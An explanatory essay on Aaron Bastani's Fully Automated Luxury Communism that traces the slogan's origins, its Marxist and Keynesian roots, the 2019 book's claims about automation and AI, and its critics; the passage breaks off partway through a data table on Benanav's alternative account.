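# Aaron Bastani's Fully Automated Luxury Communism and his views on AI

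## Bastani, Novara Media and the slogan, 2014 to 2018

Aaron Bastani is a British journalist and political commentator who co-founded Novara Media, a left-wing news and opinion outlet, in 2011. He popularised the phrase "Fully Automated Luxury Communism" (FALC), his name for a society in which machines do most of the work, people own in common what the machines produce, and everyone lives in comfort. He argues that automation and other new technologies can bring about post-scarcity, a condition in which the goods people need are so cheap to produce that nobody has to ration them by price. He also argues that most people will not benefit while private owners run the machines for profit. Bastani made the full case in a 2019 book, more than four years after he first used the phrase in public.

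### From the student protests to Corbyn's Labour

Bastani was an activist and organiser in the 2010 protests against higher university tuition fees, and he wrote his doctoral thesis at Royal Holloway, University of London, on how street protest and online networks combined during the spending cuts of those years. According to *Aaron Bastani, Novara Media*, the University of Brighton's notice for one of his talks, he expected climate change, automation and an ageing population to leave market capitalism unable to raise living standards, and he concluded that the left needed "new utopias because the old ones no longer make sense".

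Bastani met James Butler through the fees protests, and in June 2011 the two began an hour-long show, Novara FM, on the London community radio station Resonance FM. They named it after the Italian city in Elio Petri's 1971 film *The Working Class Goes to Heaven*. By 2013 the show had grown into Novara Media, which also published articles and videos.

Novara's contributors were at first sceptical of the Labour Party or hostile to it. That changed in the summer of 2015, when Jeremy Corbyn, a long-serving MP on the party's left, stood for the leadership. Novara interviewed Corbyn in July, on the day he became the bookmakers' favourite, and the interview drew 60,000 views in a week. Bastani was also writing for Vice, where one headline on his author page called Corbyn the only candidate "at the Centre of British Politics". In another piece, Bastani argued that people who called Corbyn a throwback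 had not considered what was likely to happen to the British economy in the next decade. Vice published his "Britain Doesn't Need More Austerity, It Needs Luxury Communism" around the same time. Novara had a core team of about 15 volunteers, and its videos had 2.3 million views on Facebook during the 2017 general election.

### The slogan and how it spread

Novara posted Bastani's video "Fully Automated Luxury Communism!" on YouTube on 10 November 2014. In it he argued for public ownership of automation as an answer to falling wages and living conditions. Two days later, in *Fully automated luxury communism*, the blogger markwrightuk88 (2014) reported first hearing the phrase from Novara FM and took it to mean a working week of at most 15 hours with no loss of pay. The post cited a recent study of London, in which low-paid jobs were almost eight times as likely as high-paid ones to be lost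 to machines. It also cited a Pew Research survey of nearly 2,000 experts, of whom 52% thought that robots would not displace more jobs than they created by 2025 and 48% worried that they would. The blogger reasoned that if the jobs were going anyway, people might as well turn the loss into free time, which helps explain why the phrase caught on.

Bastani may not have coined the phrase, which seems to have started as a half-joke on the London left. Plan C, an anti-capitalist network that came out of the same wave of protest, used a similar phrase, "luxury for all". The network's own history traces a project called "Luxury Communism" to its Manchester group (Plan C, 2021), so the idea was not confined to London. At its first festival, "Demanding the Future?", in 2014, the network asked whether demands, "possible and impossible", could get activists past the old quarrel between reform and revolution.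 Members later spoke of "directional demands", which improve people's lives now and change their sense of what is possible.

Brian Merchant reported Bastani's own demand in the Guardian on 18 March 2015, and Kelly's *So-Called Luxury Communists Envision a Post-Work Society Ahead* relayed the report to readers of the American site Truthdig. Bastani said that capitalism already tends to automate human tasks, so the only utopian demand was for "the full automation of everything and common ownership of that which is automated". The P2P Foundation quoted the same words from a podcast by the New Economics Foundation, a London think tank. Common ownership makes the demand socialist, since a factory owner might be happy with full automation alone.

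His practical demands were more modest. In Kelly's extract, he calls for a working week of 10 or 12 hours, a guaranteed social wage, and guaranteed housing, education and health care. A little human work, such as quality control, would remain. The social wage is close to a universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone without conditions, though Bastani wanted free services as well as cash. Supporters of the slogan could treat UBI as a first step, and in June 2017 the American magazine *Paste* used a version of the phrase to head an article on whether UBI's time had come.

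By then the phrase was spreading online largely independently of Bastani. In *Socialist Imaginaries and Queer Futures*, Hobson and Modi (2022) write that it came into common use at about the time of Corbyn's rise. Users of left-wing Facebook groups, Twitter and Tumblr made images that mixed Soviet poster art with science fiction, and many were deliberately absurd. The most durable variant was "Fully Automated Luxury Gay Space Communism", which added the abolition of gender norms. Hobson and Modi compare the original to *Star Trek* and the variant to the Culture, the post-scarcity civilisation in Iain M. Banks's novels. They take the jokes seriously as a way for people to imagine a future together. That seems right, but sharing an image is weak evidence that someone holds the economic views behind it.

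People also used the word "luxury" to mean different things. For Bastani, the luxury depended on automation. *Luxury Communism* (Fisher and Thorne, 2017), a published conversation between Mark Fisher, a cultural theorist and member of Plan C, and Judy Thorne, presented the word as a slogan for a left that cared about pleasure. Their examples were social housing with stained glass windows and public baths with frescoed ceilings, and their summary does not mention machines.

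### Marx on machines, necessity and freedom

Bastani has said the idea is based on two works by Karl Marx, *Capital* and the *Grundrisse*. Marx wrote the *Grundrisse*, a set of notebooks, in 1857 and 1858 but never published it. It appeared in German in 1939 and in English in 1973. In *Marx was a Fully Automated Luxury Communist*, an extract from his book, Bastani (2020) argues that the *Grundrisse* had little influence on the communist projects of the twentieth century because it was published so late. He relies on one passage in particular, the *Fragment on Machines*.

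Marx starts by distinguishing tools, which depend on the worker's skill, from machines, which have skill and strength built in and need workers only to supervise them and guard against interruptions. Owners do not install machines to shorten the working day. Marx divides that day into necessary labour, in which workers produce the equivalent of their own keep, and surplus labour, which goes to the owner. If six hours of a twelve-hour day are necessary, a machine that doubles output per hour cuts them to three. Workers could then stop after nine hours and still leave the owner six hours of surplus. Under capitalism, Marx argues, they go on working for twelve, and the owner gets nine hours of surplus.

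Marx then argues that as industry develops, output depends less on hours of labour and more on the state of science and its application to production. He calls the social knowledge that people have built into their machines the "general intellect". Once production depends mainly on this knowledge, labour time "ceases and must cease" to be the measure of wealth, and exchange value, the rate at which goods trade for one another, stops being a sensible measure of their use. Capitalism still measures wealth in labour time, even as firms keep reducing the labour time they need. Marx calls this a "moving contradiction" and expects production based on exchange value to break down. He thinks the better measure of wealth would be disposable time, the hours people have free for their own development. He quotes an English pamphlet of 1821, in which a nation is truly rich when it works six hours a day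 instead of twelve.

Bastani's slogan is linked to what Marx says about ownership. In Marx's account, a machine stays useful when it stops being capital, so people could run it under other arrangements. Free time grows for everyone only when the workers "themselves appropriate their own surplus labour". The 2015 demand nearly paraphrases this. Marx leaves open how much of the change happens by itself. He seems to predict that capital will work towards its own dissolution, but he also says what workers must do.

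The passage may be a weak basis for Bastani's argument. *Marx against Marx*, an article in the journal tripleC, argues that the *Fragment* is mainly about fixed capital (machinery and other lasting equipment), treats labour too narrowly, and departs from the main line of Marx's thought. Bastani also reads more into the passage than it contains. He quotes Marx's lines on surplus labour and takes them to mean that competition forces firms to automate without end. Marx held a similar view but argued for it elsewhere.

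Communism in Marx's sense is a classless society in which people own the means of production in common and receive goods according to need. It differs from the one-party states that later used the name. Marx thought that its "higher phase" required abundance, which Bastani explains through Marx's distinction between the realm of necessity, the work people have to do in order to live, and the realm of freedom, the activity they choose for its own sake. Bastani treats the realms as successive stages of history. Socialism still belongs to the realm of necessity, because work and scarcity continue under democratic control, and communism is the way out of it. Bastani writes that "Communism is luxurious – or it isn't communism" because he takes luxury to mean whatever goes beyond the necessary.

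Marx was more cautious in *Capital*, where he says that the realm of freedom can only grow on the basis of the realm of necessity, and that the first requirement is a shorter working day. On this account, necessary work shrinks but does not disappear. Bastani also expects work under communism to become "more akin to play", whereas Marx, arguing against the French utopian Charles Fourier, writes in the *Fragment* that labour "cannot become play". Marx's texts therefore support Bastani's 10- or 12-hour week better than they support the words "fully automated".

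### Keynes and the fifteen-hour week

The British economist John Maynard Keynes, a critic of Marx, also thought that capitalism might end scarcity. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), he asked readers to look past the Depression to long-term growth. Capital that grows by 2% a year multiplies more than sevenfold in a century, and technical efficiency was rising by over 1% a year. He predicted that the standard of life in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times as high by 2030. If there were no important wars and no important increase in population, the "economic problem", the struggle for subsistence, might be solved or nearly so.

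In the meantime, Keynes expected temporary "technological unemployment", which he defined as the loss of jobs when we find ways to save labour faster than we find new uses for it. People mostly remember the essay for the fifteen-hour week, which was almost an afterthought. Keynes thought people would still need some work to be content, and he suggested three-hour shifts to share out what was left.

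Friedman (2015), in *Work and Consumption in an Era of Unbalanced Technological Advance*, notes that Keynes predicted both fast-rising productivity and a much shorter working week. Output per head in the rich countries has grown roughly as Keynes expected, despite a world war and a fourfold rise in world population. Yet four years before the date he set, full-time workers there still work closer to forty hours a week than the fifteen he predicted.

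Bastani's explanation is that under capitalism higher productivity leads to more goods and services instead of more free time. He cites a 1987 report from the US National Academy of Sciences that described the same pattern favorably, since growing output kept people in jobs. His remedy is a different economic system. Keynes's essay suggests another explanation. Keynes distinguished absolute needs, which people can satisfy, from the desire to be better off than others, which may have no limit. If that desire keeps people at work, common ownership alone would not shorten the working week. Keynes did not propose changing ownership. He expected compound interest and science to shorten the week gradually, and thought that avarice would remain necessary for another hundred years.

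### Mason, Srnicek and Williams

Two books published in 2015, after Bastani's video but before his book, presented much of this case. Paul Mason, a British journalist, argued in *PostCapitalism* that information technology undermines markets. The marginal cost of a digital good, the cost of producing one more copy, is close to zero. Competition should pull the price down towards that cost, so firms protect their profits with monopolies and intellectual property. Mason pointed to Wikipedia and open-source software as signs of an economy outside the market, and he too drew on the *Fragment on Machines*.

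Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams were already known for a 2013 manifesto of left accelerationism, the view that the left should take control of technological progress and redirect it instead of resisting it. (Plan C says the name of its festival, Fast Forward, was more than a passing reference to the debate over accelerationism.) In *Inventing the Future* they criticised the left's attachment to small, local and spontaneous protest, and made four demands: full automation, a shorter working week, a basic income and a weaker work ethic.

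Bastani shares Mason's interest in goods that cost almost nothing to reproduce, and his 2015 list of demands overlaps heavily with that of Srnicek and Williams. His slogan was more openly communist than either book's title, and common ownership was half of its stated aim. Bastani and Novara also backed a party, Corbyn's Labour, whereas Mason placed his hopes in educated, networked individuals, and Srnicek and Williams in a long campaign to change what people regard as common sense. Support for Corbyn divided the circles the slogan had come from. Plan C went into its 2018 festival after "a lot of internal fallouts around Corbynism", and its organisers wanted to recover the utopian thinking they believed they had lost in the turn to elections.

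## The argument of the 2019 book

Verso Books, a left-wing publisher, brought out *Fully Automated Luxury Communism: A Manifesto* on 11 June 2019. The New York Times ran Bastani's article "The World Is a Mess. We Need Fully Automated Luxury Communism" the same day. The Acton Institute's *The folly of 'Fully Automated Luxury Communism'* (2019) described the article as a lengthy excerpt from the book. According to the technology site Futurism, the article argued that lab-grown meat could feed the world, renewable energy could power it and automation could free people from dull jobs, but only if a form of communism replaced capitalism.

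Wood (2019), in *Fully Automated Luxury Communism: a timely vision*, divides the book's argument into crises, technologies that could solve them, an economic system that obstructs those solutions, and a politics to remove that obstacle. The first three are diagnosis and forecast, while the politics is a proposal. A reader could want free public services without believing that scarcity is about to end.

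### Five crises and three disruptions

Bastani starts with Francis Fukuyama's idea, popular after the Cold War, that liberal capitalism was the end point of history. He thinks the financial crash of 2008 finished that idea off. In a passage that Quillette's *Fully Automated Luxury Communism—A Review* (2019) quotes, he calls the crash the first stage of "a prolonged period of global disorder". Five crises make up the disorder:

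- climate change;
- growing scarcity of energy, minerals and fresh water;
- ageing societies, in which longer lives and falling birth rates undermine pensions;
- a growing surplus of poor people worldwide for whom the economy has no use;
- automation, which puts people out of work.

Reviewers disagree about which of these matters most to Bastani. Dale (2019), in *Climate, communism and the Age of Affluence?*, sees climate breakdown as his overriding concern, since Bastani gives humanity ten or twenty years to change course. According to *Fully automated luxury barbarism*, a review in the journal Radical Philosophy, he treats unemployment caused by technology as the decisive threat. Both readings have support, because climate change sets his deadline and automation is central to his economics. Automation is an unusual crisis because he expects the same machines that threaten people's wages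 to make goods cheap. Whether they cause a crisis or help solve one depends on who owns them.

He then places the present in a long history of three "disruptions", technological changes so deep that societies never reversed them. According to Featherstone's summary in *Aaron Bastani, 'Fully Automated Luxury Communism'*, the first began about 12,000 years ago, when people settled down and took up farming. The second began in the middle of the eighteenth century, when science, industry and capitalism transformed production again. The Third Disruption is happening now, driven by information technology, and the transistor circuit has the same role in it that James Watt's steam engine had in the second.

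Bastani uses this history to explain away the communist states of the twentieth century. He argues that the technology for a society without scarcity or work did not exist until the late 1960s. Attempting communism before then, he writes, was "like creating a flying machine before the Second" Disruption. Leonardo da Vinci could imagine such a machine but could not build it.

### Extreme supply

Like Mason's *PostCapitalism*, the book bases its economics on goods that cost a lot to invent and almost nothing to copy. Bastani draws on Paul Romer, an American economist and later chief economist of the World Bank. In 1990 Romer treated technical progress as better instructions for rearranging the same raw materials. Somebody has to pay to work out the instructions, but then any number of people can use them. According to Contretemps' *Les promesses du futur. À propos de Fully Automated Luxury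 Communism*, the most detailed of the reviews, Romer asked how a private firm could make money from such a good.

Suppose a program costs £1 million to design and nothing to copy (the figures are illustrative, not Bastani's). The average cost per user is £100 with 10,000 users and 10p with 10 million, but the marginal cost is zero in both cases. If rivals are free to copy the program, a seller who charges £5 loses customers to one who charges £4, and sellers keep undercutting each other until the price is close to zero. At that price nobody can recover the £1 million, so no firm that foresees this will pay for the design.

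A patent, a copyright or a monopoly lets a seller recover the cost of designing a product by charging more than each extra copy costs to make. Suppose a product costs £1 million to design and nothing to copy, and 10 million people want it. The protected seller does best by charging £20, which 100,000 people will pay, and makes a profit of £1 million on revenue of £2 million. The other 9.9 million people go without, although supplying them would cost nothing and 10p from each of the 10 million would have covered the design. This is artificial scarcity, in which law or monopoly keeps a good scarce when more of it could be supplied at little cost. Bastani writes that when goods are abundant "capitalism pursues a form of rationing in order to ensure profits". His examples include Netflix and Spotify, which charge a subscription for access to works whose individual price has fallen to almost nothing.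 In a July 2019 interview with Exeposé, the University of Exeter's student newspaper, he called drug patents a very strong example of "scarcity constraining abundance".

"Extreme supply" is Bastani's term for goods becoming so abundant, as their marginal cost nears zero, that selling them for profit stops working. As Featherstone reads him, he expects abundance to eventually overcome copyright and patents. That is a forecast about law and politics, and falling marginal costs alone do not establish it. A seller with a patent that courts enforce can keep charging £20 for as long as the patent lasts, even if each extra unit costs almost nothing to make.

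Most goods also have a physical cost. Suppose each copy of the program comes in a device that costs £2 to make. With 10 million users, the average cost is now £2.10. Competition can push the price down to about £2 but not below it for long, because the seller would then lose money on every unit. Selling to more people spreads the design cost more thinly, but this can save at most 10p per unit.

Food, energy and minerals resemble the device more than the program, so Bastani's argument extends to them only if the £2 also falls. He argues that it will. The £2 pays for labour, energy and materials, and little of it would remain if robots, solar power and space mining made all three cheap. He expects better information to speed this up by reducing the labour and material that each product needs.

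He cites past trends as evidence. One is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Another is the experience curve, a rule of thumb from the consultant Bruce Henderson that each doubling of production cuts costs by about 30%. At that rate, ten doublings would reduce a £2 cost to about 6p. That may be cheap enough for post-scarcity, but only if the trend holds for ten doublings in fields far from computing.

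### Automation and artificial intelligence

The "fully automated" part of the title depends on Bastani's forecast that the economy is approaching "peak human", after which its need for human work will shrink for good. The idea parallels peak oil, the point after which oil production can only decline. Machines have replaced muscle for two centuries, and he thinks they are now taking over cognitive work too. In a phrase that Dale quotes, capital in the form of AI "becomes labour".

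Bastani connects automation to extreme supply through advances such as deep learning, in which a program gets better at a task by training on many examples. Such a program may cost a great deal to train but very little to copy. If it can do a job, more labour for that job can be supplied at little extra cost, although the computers and electricity that run the program still cost money.

Bastani expects drivers to lose their jobs to autonomous vehicles, and cashiers to lose theirs to self-service tills and checkout-free shops like Amazon Go. He thinks skilled professions are also at risk, and cites an AI system that can interpret an MRI scan in 15 seconds, compared with 45 minutes for a doctor. On physical work, the book's index lists several pages about Atlas, a humanoid robot.

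These cases show machines doing particular tasks, some of them very well. A machine that reads a scan in 15 seconds is 180 times faster than the doctor, but reading scans is only part of the doctor's job. The move from tasks to whole occupations, and from some occupations to most, is Bastani's own extrapolation. Some of his sources also had an interest in the outcome. Mueller (2019), in *The Palace of the Future Is Nearly Complete*, lists among Bastani's sources Travis Kalanick, the former head of Uber, on autonomous vehicles, the billionaire Mark Cuban on AI and Elon Musk on electric cars.

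Mueller connects the book to the alarm about automation that followed a 2013 study by the Oxford researchers Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, and says they predicted the loss of 47% of jobs by 2030. They actually estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps over a decade or two, and did not predict how many would be lost.

Bastani rejects the usual reply to such forecasts, that new kinds of work replace the old. He argues that 80% of today's occupations existed a century ago, and that the new 20% employ only about one worker in ten. He sees no sign that new occupations will employ drivers and cashiers if they lose their jobs. The figures support his claim that new occupations have stayed small, but they are weaker evidence on whether old ones, such as nursing or teaching, could grow.

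None of this requires artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task about as well as a person. Contretemps notes that Bastani leaves the subject aside. He told Exeposé that people had been predicting AGI since the 1950s and always put it twenty years away. He argued in 2019 that many AI systems, each good at one thing, would be enough to end the society of jobs.

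Bastani admits that two centuries of experience count against a forecast of lasting job losses. He expects a break from that pattern partly because of the figures on occupations and partly because workers are also customers. A firm that replaces 100 workers on £25,000 a year, for example, saves £2.5 million, minus the cost of the machines, and loses few sales because its own staff bought only a tiny share of what it made. Every firm has the same incentive, but if they all act on it, households lose the wages they were spending on the firms' products, and firms end up with plenty to sell and too few buyers.

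Economists call this underconsumption. It differs from extreme supply, where buyers may have money but competition drives the price too low for a profit. It also depends on displaced workers not finding other paid work, owners not spending or investing what they save, and governments not replacing the lost income. Contretemps points out that even Marxists are far from agreeing that underconsumption explains crises.

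### Energy, minerals, medicine and food

A solar panel uses no fuel, so once it is paid for, an extra unit of electricity costs almost nothing. Bastani notes that the Earth receives enough sunlight in 90 minutes to meet a year of present energy demand. The difficulty is storage, which he expects cheaper lithium-ion batteries to solve, with electric cars serving as "giant portable batteries". He also expects homes and workplaces to save energy automatically within a few years. He thinks the energy transition is inevitable, but that corporate short-termism is slowing it down and governments need to speed it up so that the world can stop using fossil fuels by 2040.

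Solar panels and batteries need copper, lithium, nickel and zinc, and Bastani thinks supplies will come under strain, with copper production possibly peaking around 2040. He proposes mining asteroids, with reusable rockets making launches cheaper and robots doing the digging. His main example is 16 Psyche, a metallic asteroid between Mars and Jupiter whose iron he values at $10,000 quadrillion. This matters to him mainly because so much metal would "collapse prices on Earth". He considers asteroid mining essential because otherwise "the limits of the earth would confine post-capitalism to conditions of abiding scarcity".

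In medicine, Bastani treats biology as a form of information. As reading a genome gets cheaper, doctors can find inherited risks before a patient falls ill, and gene-editing tools such as CRISPR-Cas9 may let them correct the fault instead of managing the disease for decades. He writes that such treatments could "spell the end of age-related and inherited illness altogether". This is his answer to the crisis of ageing, because a population that stays healthy longer costs less to look after.

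He takes a similar approach to food. He argues that raising an animal to eat part of it wastes land, water and feed, and he blames the meat and dairy diets of rich countries for pushing humanity past its ecological means. Companies can instead grow muscle cells in a vat, or make the ingredients of milk and eggs without animals. He sees this as a continuation of the Green Revolution, the spread of high-yield crops after the Second World War, which he also describes as a gain in information. He admits that the new methods could use more energy overall than farming does now.

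Animal-free food may therefore depend on cheap solar power, which depends on minerals, which in the long run depend on asteroids. The price of the £2 device can fall towards zero only if all of these dependencies are met, whereas cheaper electricity or better medicine would be worth having on its own.

### The political programme

Bastani writes that the way people create and use technology "depends on the political, ethical and social contexts from which it emerges", and he does not claim that machines alone will bring about communism. His proposals begin with a break from neoliberalism, by which he means the privatisation, outsourcing and light regulation that spread from the 1980s. He cites the 2018 collapse of Carillion, a British contractor that subcontracted up to 90% of its work, and the 2017 Grenfell Tower fire in London, which killed 72 people after contractors had fitted flammable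 cladding to the building.

The main proposal is universal basic services (UBS), which would give everyone free essentials such as housing, health care, education and transport. Levy (2020) quotes Bastani as wanting these services to "take much of the national economy into public ownership". They fit his economics well. If the state pays £1 million for the program out of taxes and gives it to 10 million people, each pays 10p on average, nobody goes without, and no seller needs a patent. The public also benefits as costs fall.

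Bastani clearly prefers universal basic services (UBS) to universal basic income (UBI). Reviewers quote lists of demands from the book that include services but not a basic income, Wood reports that he recommends UBS "rather than" UBI, and Contretemps says that he rejects UBI. This is a change of emphasis from 2015, when he called for a guaranteed social wage as well as free services. Quillette's reviewer, a free-market economist, attributes the choice mostly to Bastani's dislike of Milton Friedman and Friedrich Hayek, who had backed versions of UBI.

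Bastani's own later explanation is more about cost and planning. In *The left should champion universal basic services, not UBI*, Bastani (2023) discussed a British trial that was to pay 30 people £1,600 a month. He supported the trial but said that extending it to 38 million working-age adults would cost £730 billion a year, though he accepted that nobody was proposing this. The pressure group Compass had modelled a smaller scheme that would pay £244 a month, cost over £170 billion a year and cut child poverty only from 16% to 10%. He argued that the same money could pay for free higher education, a national care service, free public transport, broadband and much more social housing. He did not give a cost for each, so the comparison is rough.

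Bastani wants "municipal protectionism" at the local level, modelled on Preston in northern England and Cleveland, Ohio. Hospitals, universities and councils would spend as much as they could nearby to keep money circulating in the area. To bid for some contracts, a firm might have to be within about ten kilometres, belong to its workers or run on renewable energy. Local and regional public banks would lend within limits of size and area, giving priority to worker-owned businesses and the energy transition. As automation removed jobs, worker-run firms would do a growing share of the remaining work.

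Bastani does not want the state to plan everything, and he draws on the market socialists Włodzimierz Brus and Kazimierz Łaski, who argued in 1989 that publicly owned firms should be independent of the government and of one another. Central banks would aim for rising wages, high productivity and affordable housing instead of concentrating on low inflation. An "Abundance Index" would replace GDP as the measure of success and count carbon emissions, the cost of energy and labour, leisure, health, happiness and progress on UBS. A tax of $25 a tonne on rich countries' carbon emissions would raise money for poorer ones.

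Bastani calls the politics that would bring about fully automated luxury communism "luxury populism". It promises everyone luxury rather than the sacrifice he associates with much of the green movement, and he wants "a workers' party against work" to represent it. He thinks most people can be politically active only for short periods, often around elections, so the party has to win elections while a permanent movement outside parliament shows people what the new technologies could do for them. According to Contretemps, public and co-operative ownership would expand gradually under his plan, and he never calls for expropriation.

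## Criticism from the right and the left, and Bastani's replies

Most reviews of the book appeared in the summer of 2019. Bastani answered some of the objections that July in his interview with Exeposé, and he had anticipated others in the book. Many critics attacked his forecasts, but he could be wrong about the timing by decades and still be right about the direction of change. The more serious objections concern his central claims about abundance and ownership.

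### Capitalism's achievements and communism's record

Free-market reviewers argued that capitalism had produced most of what Bastani admires. Ben Johnson, writing for the Acton Institute, used Bastani's own example of lab-grown beef. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin paid for the first burger, which cost $325,000, and by 2019 the price was about $50. Bastani expected lab-grown beef to undercut the cheapest barbecue meat within a decade. Johnson agreed and counted this as a success for the market. Quillette's reviewer accepted that public research had helped, but said entrepreneurs and competition were needed to turn a basic technology into something people want to buy.

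In her 2019 review for The Atlantic, *Give Us Fully Automated Luxury Communism*, Annie Lowrey was more sympathetic, but she thought Bastani gave capitalism too little credit for lifting billions of people out of poverty.

Bastani would concede much of this. The book quotes Marx and Engels on the wonders the bourgeoisie had built, and around the start of 2019 he tweeted that he was "a big fan of capitalism from 1800-1980". He argues that capitalism has since become a hindrance. He told Exeposé that drug research gives diminishing returns because patents and marketing rights create the wrong incentives. The objection about poverty is harder for him to answer, because much of the fall in global poverty came after 1980, when he thinks the system had stopped working.

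Quillette's reviewer also denied that capitalism has any trouble with "extreme supply". Supermarkets sell hundreds of goods that were once expensive, at high volume and low margins, and the founders of Google and Facebook grew rich by giving services away. Abundance did ruin travel agents and DVD rental shops, but the reviewer considers it normal in a market economy for new industries to replace old ones. The supermarket is a weak example, since its prices still cover the cost of each item. Google is a better one, because an extra search costs almost nothing and advertisers pay for it. It shows that a firm can profit from abundance without rationing it, which weakens Bastani's claim that near-zero marginal costs will undermine capitalism as a whole, though not his complaint about drug patents.

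The right's other main objection is historical. Johnson blamed Marxism for 100 million deaths, and Quillette's reviewer counted more than two dozen attempts at socialism, all of them failures. Bastani answers in the book that those states lacked the technology for communism. When Exeposé asked whether his version was real communism, he called that a "more valid question" than the charge of determinism and said he had tried to follow Marx's texts.

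Quillette's reviewer made the good point in reply that Bastani wants the transition to start now, while goods are still scarce, so the record of socialism under scarcity is relevant to it. The reviewer expected politically directed banks and contracts to produce patronage and subsidy fraud, as in Venezuela. But Bastani's transition, with its local purchasing and worker-owned firms, differs greatly from Soviet planning, so the comparison is a reason for caution more than a refutation. The reviewer's attack on "municipal protectionism" is more damaging. If keeping money inside Preston makes the city richer, the reviewer asked, why should the north of Preston trade with the south? Buying locally may help one poor city, but if every city did the same, each would lose sales to the others.

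### Prices, productivity and services

Johnson wrote that socialism had ruined economies "by eliminating the price mechanism", but he did not develop the point. The usual argument is that producers learn from prices how scarce each thing is and how much people want it, so planners without prices cannot know what to make. Bastani's best answer is that his transition keeps markets. The objection then applies only to his final stage, and only to things that are still scarce, such as homes in the centre of a popular city.

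Andy Kessler, a columnist for the Wall Street Journal, called the idea "complete baloney" in May 2021. He argued that living standards rise only when labour productivity rises, and that economies are moving towards services, where the means of production are people's own skills. He also compared the US government's actions during the pandemic to a partly automated luxury communism and predicted disastrous consequences. Bastani does not seem to have replied. The productivity argument does not count against him, because machines that do most of the work would greatly raise output per hour. The services argument is stronger, since nobody can take a nurse's skill into common ownership. Bastani's closest answer to it is his forecast that AI will take over skilled work, which would turn the skill into software that somebody owns.

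### Power and technological determinism

Several left-wing reviewers thought Bastani had left out the struggle that would bring about his society. Featherstone asked why elites who profit from limiting access to goods would share the new abundance, given that the law already lets them restrict access. Near the end of the book, Bastani says the outcome depends on political will, but Featherstone found this hard to reconcile with the theory of history in the preceding chapters. Dale complained that the book mentions class struggle and the labour movement only in passing, and warned that believing progress is irresistible can give people an excuse not to act. Lowrey compared Bastani's politics to the underpants gnomes in the cartoon *South Park*, whose business plan has no middle step.

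Critics who made these complaints often also accused Bastani of technological determinism, the view that technology alone decides how society develops. Bastani rejected the charge in July 2019, telling Exeposé, "I'm obviously not a technological determinist." He said that the book's first chapter predicts disaster, potentially "species wipe-out", if people carry on as they are, and that only new politics could change the outcome. He attributed the charge to confirmation bias.

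The dispute returned in 2021, when the Labour MP Jon Cruddas criticised Bastani and Paul Mason in his book *The Dignity of Labour*. Andrew Fisher, Corbyn's former head of policy, wrote in his Prospect review, *Keir Starmer desperately needs a philosophy*, that Cruddas was wrong to call Bastani a determinist, since Bastani wants to use technology for the same common good that Cruddas does. According to The Earthbound Report (2021), Cruddas also objected that post-work thinkers overlook how rewarding work creates community. Mason (2021), in *Labour must embrace a post-work future or condemn itself to irrelevance*, answered that automation was a route to human liberation.

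Bastani and Fisher are right about determinism in the strict sense, because the book describes two very different futures that use the same machines. But this does not answer Featherstone. Bastani told Exeposé that revolutionary change needs class struggle as well as technology, but he did not explain who would win the struggle or how. His programme has a party, a movement and local institutions, but he gives no reason to expect that they could defeat the owners of patents and robots. His own account of artificial scarcity shows how well those owners can defend themselves. This objection goes to the core of his argument because cheaper technology does not remove it.

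### Ecological limits

*Fully automated luxury barbarism*, a review in Radical Philosophy, accused Bastani of treating energy as if it would improve like computer chips. Physics limits a standard solar cell to converting about a third of the sunlight it receives, and a wind turbine to capturing about 59% of the wind's energy. These limits matter less than the reviewer suggests, because Bastani's argument depends on panels getting cheaper, which can happen without them becoming more efficient.

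The reviewer's argument about emissions was stronger. Renewable energy had grown quickly, yet global emissions had kept setting records, because in a growing economy new clean power can add to fossil fuels instead of replacing them. Bastani had cited Britain, where energy use had fallen by 2% a year since the turn of the millennium. Dale and the Radical Philosophy reviewer replied that Britain had moved much of its production abroad. The reviewer said that Britain's carbon footprint, including emissions from imported goods, had fallen by no more than 0.5% to 1% a year. Dale added that solar panels had become cheap partly because manufacturers moved to China, where wages were low and coal supplied the power.

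The reviewer concluded that rich countries must consume less, a position close to degrowth, and argued that beyond a certain level extra wealth does not make people happier. Bastani replies in the book that greens have too often asked people to "retreat from modernity itself", and he told Exeposé that he wanted a break with "deep green thinking". This reply concerns what voters will accept and does not address the emissions figures. His plan for governments to end the use of fossil fuels by 2040 is a better answer, since it does not rely on cheap solar power to replace them.

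Bastani was more confident about minerals. He called asteroid mining "a question of when rather than if", citing reusable rockets and the Japanese Hayabusa probe, which had brought material back from an asteroid. Hayabusa returned only microscopic grains, so it is weak evidence that metal prices will collapse. A long delay would have little effect on free public services or clean electricity, but it would greatly affect the "luxury", because Bastani promises everyone a life like a billionaire's.

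### The purposes of technology, and unpaid care

*Redwashing Capital* (Resilience, 2019) argued that owners shape which technologies exist. For example, pig producers facing African swine fever were turning to facial recognition to track sick animals without changing the farming methods that made them sick. The article also argued that genetically modified seeds mainly make farmers dependent on the companies that sell them, and that a society that took over such technologies would also inherit the purposes they were designed for. As a counterexample, it cited a Brazilian food programme that used public planning, not robots, to feed hundreds of thousands of people.

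The article also complained that left-wing enthusiasts for technology had only "tweeted insult" for critics such as Rut Elliot Blomqvist, who had raised the problem the year before. Marx's view that a machine can stay useful after it stops being capital offers a better reply. Solar panels can, but a seed designed so that farmers must buy it again every year may not. Bastani accepts that political and social conditions shape technology, so he should also want public control over research, which would amend his argument without overturning it.

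Hobson and Modi, who had written sympathetically about the memes, objected that the idea rests on a gendered notion of labour. Much of the work that keeps people alive is care, done largely by women and often without pay, and a forecast about drivers and cashiers leaves it out. Bastani does not seem to have answered them directly, though he later called for a national care service, which would share out the cost of care. People would still have to do the work, so the objection applies more to "fully automated" than to common ownership.

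### Benanav's alternative explanation

The most thorough challenge to Bastani's economics came from another socialist, the economic historian Aaron Benanav. His *Automation and the Future of Work* began as two essays in New Left Review in 2019 and became a book in 2020. Benanav names Bastani among the "automation theorists", who believe that machines are already displacing workers and will soon do nearly all work. He describes a basic income as their usual remedy, although Bastani prefers services. Benanav shares their hopes. Workers' share of national income has been falling for decades, and he agrees that there is too little demand for labour, but he disagrees about the cause.

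Benanav starts from an identity: in any industry, growth in employment equals growth in output minus growth in productivity. If car output grows by 3% a year and output per worker by 4%, employment falls by 1%. Jobs can therefore disappear because productivity speeds up or because output slows down. French manufacturing shows which happened:

| Average growth per year | Output | Productivity | Employment |
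|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–1973 | 5.9% | 5.2% | 0.7% |
| 2001–2017 | 0.9% | 2.7% | −1.7% |

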